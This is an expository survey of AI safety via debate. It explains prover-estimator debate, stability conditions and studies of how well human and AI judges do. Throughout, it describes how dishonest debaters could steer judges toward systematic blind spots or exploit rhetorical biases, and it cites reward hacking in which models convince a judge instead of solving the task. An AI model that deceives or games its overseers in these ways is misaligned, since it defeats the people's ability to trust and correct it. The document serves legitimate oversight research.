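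The theorem does not address the persuasion reading, because its judge checks one step and hears no speeches. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate still assumes one truthful debater, even when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted. The 2023 theorem gives trainers a reason to expect a truthful debater, since honesty wins the game, but it does not show that training will find the honest strategy.

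By Lakatos's standard, the revision is mixed. It narrows the theorem to questions with a complete written argument, much like the restriction that saved Euler's formula. In return, it gives a guarantee for bounded debaters, whom the 2018 theorem did not cover. But Irving and colleagues had pictured an argument far too large to show to anyone, with the debate following a single path through it. In doubly efficient debate, the judge still checks only one point, but Alice has to write out the whole argument first.

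## What did prover-estimator debate keep, and what did it give up?

Doubly efficient debate protects Bob from obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument, but prover-estimator debate again lets her leave most of it unwritten. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Even if her argument has a flaw that nobody can find, Bob only needs to give probabilities that she cannot gain by disputing.

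A solution to obfuscated arguments also matters in practice, because the safety argument by Buhl and colleagues needs one, along with good human input and guarantees about how widely training explores.

### The rules

Under the corrected version of July 2026, a debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. If he says 70%, the draw gives "yes" 70% of the time. Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
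3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
5. A second draw uses these probabilities to mark each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out what the results imply for the claim. If Bob's new probabilities imply a higher or lower figure than his earlier one, Alice gains on average if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
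6. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for it.
7. Once the claim is small enough, the human judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains if Bob's last probability was wrong in the direction she named.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. The judge answers only one question per debate. If that question is about a piece of Alice's argument, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the piece, as in cross-examination.

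The stakes rise at every step by a factor of ρ, which measures how sensitive Alice's arguments are to errors. With ρ = 1.5 and four rounds of splitting, the first reward is worth up to 0.13, the four consistency checks have stakes of 0.20, 0.30, 0.44 and 0.67, and the judge's check has a stake of 1.

### Why Bob should not lie about a true claim

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that caffeine helps students learn. She cites three studies, all of which support the claim, and the debaters accept that it is true if at least two of the studies support it. With only one round of splitting, the stakes are 0.44, 0.67 and 1.

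If Bob is honest, he gives the claim a probability of 100%, and Alice gets 0.44. But Bob might say 40% to reduce her first reward. Alice answers that this is too low and names the three studies. Bob can then give honest probabilities for the studies, which contradict his 40%, or dishonest ones that fit it. To make the majority fail in 60% of draws, he has to mark two studies false in each of those draws. If he spreads this evenly, each study has a 40% chance of being marked false.

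| | Bob is honest | Bob lies, then tells the truth | Bob keeps lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the claim | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Probability for each study | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Alice's first reward | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Her reward from the consistency check | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Her reward from the judge's check | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Bob saves 0.27 at the start and loses 0.40 later, however he continues. The same happens in longer debates. Bob can spread a lie over several subclaims to shrink the error in each, but by at most a factor of ρ. The stakes grow by the same factor, so he gains nothing by delaying when Alice or the judge catches him.

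### Stability

The number ρ comes from the stability condition. A split has stability ρ if, whenever Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are each off by at most some amount, the probability they imply for the main claim is off by at most ρ times that amount. A lower ρ means a more robust argument.

If a main claim rests on three true subclaims and Bob may give each one up to a 10% chance of being false, those chances add up to at most 30 percentage points. When the main claim needs a majority of the subclaims, at least two must be false for it to fail, so Bob can make it fail at most 15% of the time. When it needs all three, one false subclaim is enough, so he can make it fail 30% of the time.

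| The claim is true if | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Largest error from errors of 10 points | ρ | Honest Alice's reward after four rounds of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the three subclaims are true | 2 | 15 points | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| All three subclaims are true | 1 | 30 points | 3 | 0.004 |

The last column follows from 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. With *d* = 4, the reward is 1/1.5⁵ for the majority vote and 1/3⁵, or about 0.004, for the conjunction, the rule that every subclaim must be true. An average reward of 0.004 is a weak signal because training has to detect it amid the random variation between debates.

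The difference grows with the number of subclaims. For 99 true subclaims, a majority vote has a ρ of just under 2, while a conjunction has a ρ of 99.

### How Bob handles a flaw he cannot find

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to code that puts all its logic into one giant function. Such code is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer who wrote it may not know where they are.

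Suppose Alice submits a change to a program and falsely says that it has no bugs. She splits the change into ten functions and says that each one is correct. Exactly one has a bug, but neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. In earlier forms of recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which function to challenge.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say that the whole change has no chance of being correct, that each function has a 90% chance, and that exactly one of them is wrong. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She can pick a function and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the function is correct and she gains 0.1, the amount by which Bob's figure was off. The tenth time, she has picked the faulty function and loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero, and it would also be zero if she said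 that 90% was too high.

Alice can instead split the chosen function into ten parts. The function has a 10% chance of containing the bug, which is equally likely to be in any part, so Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being correct. His error on a correct part is now only 0.01. If Alice says his estimate is too low, she wins 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. She didn't earn anything at the start either, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right.

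The general property is called indistinguishability. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if Alice has no way of betting against them that earns more than a tiny amount on average. If it rains on 30% of days and a weather forecaster always says 30%, someone who knows only that figure can't expect to profit by betting against the forecast. But someone who notices that it rains whenever the wind is from the west can, so the forecaster needs to take the wind into account.

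The proof constructs Bob in much the same way. He starts by assigning equal probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Each step finds a betting rule within Alice's abilities that beats him, then adjusts his probabilities against it. This method of correction is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many adjustments he needs before no such rule wins much against him. The finished Bob is a program that repeatedly calls Alice's own strategy.

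### The theorem

The main theorem has a half for honest answers and a half for dishonest ones.

The completeness result assumes that, for most questions, Alice can split the problem with stability ρ at every step and knows the answer to every subclaim. On those questions, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even if Bob has unlimited computing power.

**Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average reward below

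(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin of error, which a larger Bob can make smaller.

For the majority vote with four rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who is always right earns at least 0.13, while an Alice who is right on 70% of questions earns at most about 0.09 against a good enough Bob. So if Alice must commit to a strategy before Bob responds, she does best by being right almost always. For example, if each of the two conditions for completeness fails on no more than 1% of questions, and the margins are small enough, she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrong.

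Trainers can also check Alice's average reward. If it stays well below 1/ρ^(d+1), either training has gone wrong or she doesn't have stable arguments. A high reward is reassuring only if Bob is strong, since a weak Bob would also lose to a dishonest Alice.

Bob's size grows in proportion to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split and *n* is the length of the question in bits. The exponential factor arises because *q* subclaims have 2^*q* combinations of true and false, and Bob needs a probability for every combination. With three subclaims, *q* · 2^(3*q*) is 1,536. With ten, it is about 10 billion.

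The other factors also increase Bob's size. With three subclaims per split, four rounds, a question of 1,000 bits and a margin of 1% of the honest reward, his size comes to about 14 trillion steps, even without the formula's unknown constant. Each step may call on Alice. The full argument has only 81 claims at the bottom, so a judge could check them all. A trained Bob might need far less computation than the proof allows, but the theorem doesn't show that the method is practical at this scale.

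### What the 2026 correction changed

Chen, Li and Xun repaired the main theorem by replacing conditional probabilities with marginal ones in the definition of stability.

A conditional probability is the chance that a subclaim is true given how the earlier subclaims turned out. A marginal probability is its overall chance of being true, without assuming anything about how the others turned out. Bob's estimates can look very different depending on which of the two is examined.

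Suppose again that all three studies support Alice's claim. Bob gives the first study a 10% chance of being false. If the draw marks it false, he says the second is certainly false too; otherwise he says it is certainly true. The majority then fails in 10% of draws. Bob's conditional probability for the second study is completely wrong when the first is marked false, but Alice can't catch him on it in the other 90% of draws. His marginal probability that the second study is true is 90%, which is 10 points too low in every debate. In the corrected proof, Alice works out these marginal probabilities and picks the subclaim where Bob's is furthest from the truth.

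The correction also dropped the preprint's strict requirement that the error in a claim be less than half the largest error in its subclaims. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, called this requirement "pretty strong", because it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof whose every step must be right. With marginal probabilities, no useful split can meet it, because Bob can always make his errors occur together, which makes ρ at least 1. The corrected theorem allows any ρ, but Alice's honest reward shrinks as ρ rises. The stakes, which rose at least sixteenfold per round in the preprint, now rise by a factor of 1.5 for a majority of three.

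### A Bob who exists but whom nobody can build

Soundness guarantees that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs him. The procedure has to compare Bob's probabilities with the true answers to find which bets win against him, and that would take exponential computation. The proof uses the procedure only to show that the finished Bob would be small.

Trainers therefore have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob who does about as well. Bob's probabilities also have to suit the particular Alice he faces and may need to change whenever her strategy does, so he has to learn faster than she does. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in games of this kind, and the agents settled into degenerate strategies instead of honest ones.

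Bob also needs to know what Alice knows. Suppose she knows the bug is in the seventh function, while Bob still gives every function a 90% chance of being correct. She can pick the first function, call his figure too low and gain 0.1 every time. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement asked about this case, Irving replied that the theorem gives both debaters the same heuristics, which in practice means using copies of the same or similar models. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can read her thoughts or her context. If she is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails.

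Finally, soundness holds only on average over many questions. Alice may do well by lying on some of them, as long as this gains her little overall.

### True answers that depend on every part

Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by choosing an unstable argument. Honest debaters do need stable arguments, which is why Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a requirement for usefulness but not for safety.

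Suppose the program in the earlier example has no bugs, and Alice truthfully says so. Bob can give the same probabilities as before. He can claim that exactly one function is wrong, giving the whole program no chance of being correct and each function a 90% chance. Alice gains nothing at the start or from the consistency check, and she gains 0.1 when the judge confirms that a function is correct. With 100 functions, Bob would give each one a 99% chance, and she would gain only 0.01. She would gain about zero by lying with an obfuscated argument, so the rules barely reward her for being right.

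Something similar would happen to the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano sketched. If an argument needs 30 claims to all be true, Bob can assign each a probability of about 97%, say that exactly one is false, and so reject the conclusion entirely.

Barnes said she did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. She was impressed by the mathematics, but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions up. She also found the promise of "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her assessment. Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, suggested that the result should matter more to people who had thought of obfuscation as a threat to soundness. They had understood the problem to be that an honest opponent had no feasible way to stop a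 liar from benefiting, and the theorem shows that there is one, at least if the splits are small.

One defence of the stability requirement is that delicate arguments resting on human judgement deserve suspicion anyway. Scientists who combine many studies often drop each one in turn, and they trust the conclusion less if it changes. Chen and colleagues arrived at a similar condition when they tried to do without a second debater. Their proofs work if the result stays the same when a small share of the human answers changes.

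This defence is stronger for some subjects than for others. If one flawed study out of 50 is enough to overturn a conclusion about caffeine, the conclusion was never very secure. But one bug can break a program, and one false line can ruin a proof. Arguments about programs and proofs are delicate because of their subject, and people still rely on them when they can make each step nearly certain.

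### Can independent evidence supply stability?

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested that debaters can often make an argument stable by giving more evidence. In 2025, they proved that this is possible whenever enough independent evidence supports each claim the human judge might have to settle. The method follows John von Neumann's idea of building reliable machines from unreliable parts by using several copies of each part and taking a majority vote.

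Independence matters because it limits how often errors coincide. If three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 2.8%. If the errors are correlated, that chance can rise to 15%.

The 2025 result used the conditional definition of stability, which keeps errors close to independent. Under the marginal definition, Bob can correlate the errors however he likes, and voting no longer makes a long chain of reasoning reliable. A chain of three necessary steps has a ρ of 3. If each step instead rests on a majority of three studies, the chain has nine studies and breaks when any two in the same step are false, so ρ rises to 4.5. Voting helps when individual human answers are noisy, but it doesn't identify which step is false.

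A protocol that gave Alice credit for independent evidence would need a way to establish that the evidence was independent. Three studies may look separate but use the same flawed dataset. Asking the judge more questions about what each study found would not settle this, because the judge needs to know where the evidence came from. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether people can make such judgements accurately.

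Alice must also know the answers to her own subclaims. Irving pointed out that without this condition, a designer could create unlimited "independent evidence" by turning logic into arithmetic, as the proof about single provers does. The extra claims would make the argument look stable, but a real model might be unable to answer them.

Pfau proposed an experiment on a kind of question for which good evidence may be hard to find. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge doesn't, and they debate whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. The dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural for a textbook. Pfau thought it unclear what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

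UK AISI notes in its list of open problems that most practical computations have at least one unstable point. For example, before citing any studies about caffeine, Alice might have to decide whether "helps students learn" means better exam marks or better memory a year later. If she gets this wrong, her answer will be wrong even if she cites fifty good studies. UK AISI also asks whether a better definition of stability exists.

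### Catching the lie after all

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of stable questions. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true or false. Bob works out the split's sensitivity, ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring the ones that matter most to the conclusion, and Alice has to split that one next.

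If Alice's claim is false, enough of her answers about the subclaims must be wrong that correcting them would overturn it, so the random choice lands on a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After *d* rounds, the probability that Bob has reached a false claim the judge can check is at least 1/ρ^*d*. If each claim depends on a majority of three subclaims and the debate lasts four rounds, this bound is about 20%, so 11 debates catch a lie at least 90% of the time.

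The savings are greater for wide arguments. Suppose an argument has four levels, each claim rests on a majority vote of 99 subclaims, and Alice says two thirds of those subclaims are true. The argument then has about 96 million claims at the bottom, but ρ is only about 4, so roughly 590 debates, with one human judgement each, would expose a lie at least 90% of the time. In prover-estimator debate, the factor *q* · 2^(3*q*) in the bound on Bob's size would be about 10^91. But random choice saves nothing if every subclaim has to be true.

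This Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims combine. He doesn't need to know which ones are true, or even suspect a particular one. The guarantee also applies to each question separately and doesn't require tailoring Bob to a particular Alice. But an honest Alice whose only argument is delicate still loses once Bob shows that her split is too sensitive.

### Is this still the central claim?

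The 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie fails for obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate leaves such lies unrefuted but prevents a debater from gaining by telling them.

On the payoff reading, the central claim still holds after this change, because a lie earns nothing and an honest answer earns something. The case for honesty doesn't need the assumption that Bob can locate a flaw, so that assumption is auxiliary. On the computation reading, the claim holds in a weaker form. Bob's work stays within a fixed multiple of Alice's for splits of a given size and a given margin, but that multiple can be enormous.

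In doubly efficient debate, the judge sees the false step, but prover-estimator debate gives this up. Even when Alice's main answer is false, the judge may see only one small subclaim that happens to be true. Her rewards over many debates show whether she tends to be right, but a single debate gives a person little help in deciding whether to trust its answer.

Li and colleagues' protocol shows that stable arguments don't require this sacrifice, because repeated debates can bring an actual false claim before the judge. The ability to defend delicate truths is harder to recover. A debater may know that a program works or a proof is correct, and be able to check any part of it, but have no argument that either protocol will reward much. This weakens the other half of the core claim, that debaters can defend what is true.

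## How good must the judge be?

Prover-estimator debate and related protocols still end with a person answering one small question. In the theorems that person is an oracle, but real judges get tired, misread things and hold false beliefs. The case for debate therefore depends on somebody being able to recognise a decisive refutation once the debaters have made it small enough. Using debate now also means assuming that the available judges, such as online workers or current language models, can do this.

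### A threshold of judging ability

Irving and colleagues illustrated how little a judge may need to know with an example in which two debaters check a proof in category theory. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that left adjoints are unique. But one of them, Alice, denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that Alice must be wrong.

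According to *AI safety via debate*, a judge who understands only three consecutive statements at a time is good enough in theory. The paper predicts that this example will make readers uneasy, because a statement may look logical and hide a flaw, and a debate of 100 statements may be impossible to follow even if every step is easy to check. It also says that people who judged this way would probably make more mistakes.

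Irving and colleagues inferred from the PSPACE theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve in practice. They did not know whether people are above that threshold.

Belief bias was one reason to doubt human judges. Many people accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they already believe the conclusion. In a debate, Alice might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and Bob's refutation might rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

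Besides suggesting votes, better judges and training, Irving and colleagues cited psychological research on what affects belief bias. People can score higher on science tests when told to answer from what is known rather than what they personally believe. Tests of open-mindedness partly predict who is prone to the bias. Studies had mixed results on whether time pressure makes it worse. Skilled debaters would also learn to influence the bias, which helps honesty only if reducing it is easier than amplifying it.

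If online workers judge debates badly, a trainer can try experts, panels or people with more practice. These remedies change the judge and leave the rest of the case for honesty as it was, so the agenda can survive without the assumption that ordinary people or current models judge well enough. But if nobody can recognise even a small, decisive refutation, a debater gains nothing by finding one, and no choice of judge can save the central claim. A failed experiment therefore threatens that claim only if the honest debater could not produce such a refutation, or if even careful judges could not recognise it.

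### Short debates about long stories

The best-known negative results come from reading comprehension. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used passages of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Hired writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters and with up to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers.

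The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit. But the writers composed their arguments independently, without refuting each other, so the experiment could not test whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Parrish and colleagues wrote that the result was not strong evidence against debate.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reported a second experiment, which added replies. This time, only the better half of 32 trial judges were kept, and they had five minutes per judgement and could abstain.

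| What the judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotations, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The difference was not statistically significant. When judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the two groups were wrong about equally often (13.7% and 13.3%).

This result is a bigger problem for debate because each argument now had a reply. But the liar never had to answer that reply, and the debaters never narrowed the dispute to a question the judge could settle. When the researchers graded a sample of the arguments, they rated those for the right answers as better on average, but the verdicts did not reflect this apparent advantage. The experiment is therefore evidence against these judges and this short format, but it provides little evidence about whether a longer exchange would expose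 the lie.

### Better than one adviser, or better than none?

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about a story that the debaters could read but they could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates, compared with 74% after consultancies, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is correct half of the time. More skilled debaters made judges more accurate, while more skilled consultants made them less accurate. The central claim predicts this pattern, because skill helps a lone expert mislead the judge, but in a debate it also helps an honest opponent expose the lie.

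Consultancy, however, is an easy baseline to beat. A judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time, and might do better by ignoring the consultant. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a condition in which the judge answered without help. The judges were language models weaker than the debaters, and the tasks included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random.

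The comparison with unaided judges was less favourable. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate consistently helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. It could make verdicts worse when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be unlike anything in the models' training, which had taught them to answer questions directly. If so, the fault lies in those judges, and training could correct it.

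The positive results with hidden texts don't cover the harder case, in which the judge has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. In these experiments, the judge can learn a missing fact by reading a decisive quotation. Irving and colleagues had proposed such experiments as a stand-in, replacing a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more".

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, comes closer to that case. The judge sees the problem and a proposed answer and decides what reward the answer deserves, with or without a critic's argument. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't count against the central claim, since a critic who understands no more than the judge has nothing to add.

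Judging ability seems to make a large difference. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues varied the strength of both the judge and the dishonest debater. Judges with greater general ability performed better, but dishonest debaters with greater general ability were only about as successful as weaker ones. They took this as a sign that a judge specialised in oversight might cope with very persuasive debaters.

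### Judges who start out wrong

These reading experiments could not test belief bias, because readers have no prior opinion about a story they have never seen. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested it in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19 and judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

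Carro and colleagues ran the larger successor in 2026, with 507 human participants. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics and recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question about the topic, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged one debate and answered the question before and after it. The researchers also tested weaker AI models as judges.

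| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All these changes were statistically significant except the one for Claude Sonnet 4. A single adviser did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

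The human result is evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, which answers part of the worry about belief bias. Still, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Confidence helps identify the better verdicts. Across the experiments in which people judged debates, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total. Irving and colleagues had hoped that it might be enough to know which questions people judge badly, but confidence is only a partial guide to that.

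The AI results count against particular models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved after reading the same kind of debate that misled Gemma, so the debates contained something a better judge could use. The researchers also instructed some models to hold false beliefs. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4, was right 13.1% of the time before debates and 8.1% after. This may not be belief bias in the human sense, because the model had instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons.

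In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to help people. They concluded that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage will shrink as models learn more.

### Why more votes cannot remove a bias

Suppose two judges, Carol and Dan, are each right 60% of the time. Carol makes random mistakes, so she has a 60% chance of being right about any question. Dan is always right about six kinds of question and always wrong about four others, and all ten kinds are equally common. An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish between them.

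With 101 independent judges like Carol, the majority is right about 98% of the time. 101 judges like Dan all give the same answer, so the majority is still right only 60% of the time. Dan does even worse in a debate, because the debaters influence which question he has to settle. If a liar can always steer towards the four kinds of question Dan misjudges, Dan is always wrong.

Irving drew the same distinction in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from May 2025. A protocol can overcome noise by using enough people, but it has to use different questions to overcome a systematic error. For instance, if people overestimate a danger whenever they hear about one victim, the debaters might ask them to compare the number of victims with the number of people exposed.

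Nobody has a full list of such errors, so Irving considered a weaker assumption, that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. Bob can then replace the human answer with his own on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive that many errors. Irving was less sure what would happen between debaters with limited computing power.

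A judge who is right about most everyday questions may still be wrong in most debates. Suppose people misjudge 1% of a million everyday questions, or 10,000 of them. Trained debaters might steer nearly every debate to one of those 10,000, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time. Trainers can see which questions the debaters reach, but they can't tell from this which answers are wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI-generated research, where optimisation leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

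The researcher Wei Dai raised two objections to Irving's proposal. One was that nobody can measure ε on questions without an answer key. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stopped making useful progress, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets the safety margin at whatever level still allows useful progress.

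Wei Dai's other objection was that the veto might be too powerful, because the questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If fewer than 1% of questions are about caffeine, a 1% veto lets Bob overrule every human answer about caffeine. Alice could then never defend a true claim about it. Like the stability condition, the veto protects against lies but also prevents debaters from defending some true claims.

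### Can debaters exploit real biases?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks sway human verdicts. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

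The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the average may overstate the effect of a typical attempt.

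The title is stronger than the experiment can support. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so no opponent could point out a new fallacy or object to the jargon. The study shows that people are susceptible to these tricks, but the central claim is about whether they remain so after a capable opponent has exposed the trick, which the study didn't test.

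Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, examined a more serious possibility in his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026). His analysis suggests that debate can backfire when a judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. He proposed juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors make different mistakes, but can make matters worse when jurors share a bias. If each juror has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 jurors is right only about 2% of the time.

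The experiments by Carro and colleagues are consistent with this. Voting gave the best human results, and further discussion among the human judges did not improve them. Panels of copies of one AI model did not improve significantly after debates, and seven copies did no better than three. Discussion among seven judges with different models and personas raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

In panels of three identical models, when only one judge was right, it gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one wrong switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues thought this could challenge debate's central claim. But the panel members were judges under pressure to agree, and none was rewarded for exposing another's mistake. The pattern also reversed in mixed panels. The result is therefore a reason to avoid panels of identical judges,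 but only weak evidence about debaters.

A bias would damage the core of debate if every possible judge shared it and no honest explanation could get around it. No judge would recognise the refutation on questions affected by such a bias. Nobody knows how many of these questions there are, and the trainer could only try to identify them and avoid using debate on them.

### What should an experiment have to show?

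Most of these studies test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Barnes preferred to ask whether well-trained judges can be right nearly every time. Her team's old target was more than 90%. Irving agreed, and said he had recently urged the same standard on his colleague Jacob Pfau.

The two standards require very different numbers of debates. To detect an improvement from 50% to 60% reliably, researchers need nearly 400 judgements in each group. To be 95% confident that judges are right more than 90% of the time, they need only 29 correct verdicts in a row, because a judge with 90% accuracy would achieve that less than 5% of the time. With so few debates to run, researchers can spend far more time on each one.

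A small average gain is also hard to interpret. If a judge is right 58% of the time and its errors are random, a trainer can average over many debates and still reward honesty, but if the errors come from a bias, training will teach the debaters to exploit it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports this problem with AI judges, where models often found convincing the judge easier than solving the task. Near-perfect accuracy leaves less room for such a bias, provided the dishonest debaters in the experiment are really trying to find one.

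Barnes's standard can't entirely replace large studies with ordinary participants. Success with a few selected judges would show that somebody can recognise good refutations, which the central claim requires, but not that a company could hire enough such people or train a model to imitate them. Large studies are better suited to that question.

Neither kind of study has yet properly tested the newer rules with people. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda notes that later human experiments, including the one by Michael and colleagues, left out cross-examination, a rule Barnes's team had introduced to stop liars from exploiting ambiguity. The agenda also calls for human trials of prover-estimator debate and for experiments on how much small changes in people's answers alter the outcome.

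## Does honest play win when the debaters are trained models?

The theorems about debate show which strategy is best, and the experiments with judges measure how well people and models recognise a good argument. Neither can show that training produces a model that plays the best strategy. For training to do that, each debater needs an opponent of similar strength with the same knowledge. Training also has to bring both debaters close to an equilibrium, and they have to stay honest once the system is in use.

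### One model in two roles

Trainers usually match the debaters by having a single model play both sides. This doesn't guarantee an even contest, because defending an answer and finding fault with one are different skills. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a model may be good at producing evidence for a claim but bad at producing the evidence against it. If settling the question requires the evidence against the claim, a false claim wins even though the debaters are copies of each other.

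Two debaters with the same weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) can still know different things. Suppose Alice spends an hour testing a program and discovers which function fails, but leaves this out of her report. Bob has the same weights but hasn't seen the tests. Irving's 2025 defence of the prover-estimator theorem therefore relied on Bob also seeing Alice's thoughts or her context (the material she is working from).

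Debaters can share context more easily than thoughts. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models, like people, sometimes guess an answer using rules of thumb and then write out a convincing explanation. Bob can learn little from such an explanation about how Alice reached her answer. He needs the same rules of thumb, which is a reason to use copies of one model as the debaters.

Debate may still work when the overseer is somewhat weaker than the system it oversees. Engels and colleagues rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, and calculated how often a chain of models, each supervising a stronger one, would keep the last one in check. The gap between the first and last models was 400 points, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. The chain succeeded 51.7% of the time with debate, but only 13.5% of the time in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a search for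 backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates were lower for stronger systems. The result is less informative about a debate in which one debater is much stronger than the other.

### Does the truth gain from stronger debaters?

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, making both debaters better should help the honest one more, and the judge should be right more often. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models defended assigned answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of an argument and kept the one another model rated most convincing.

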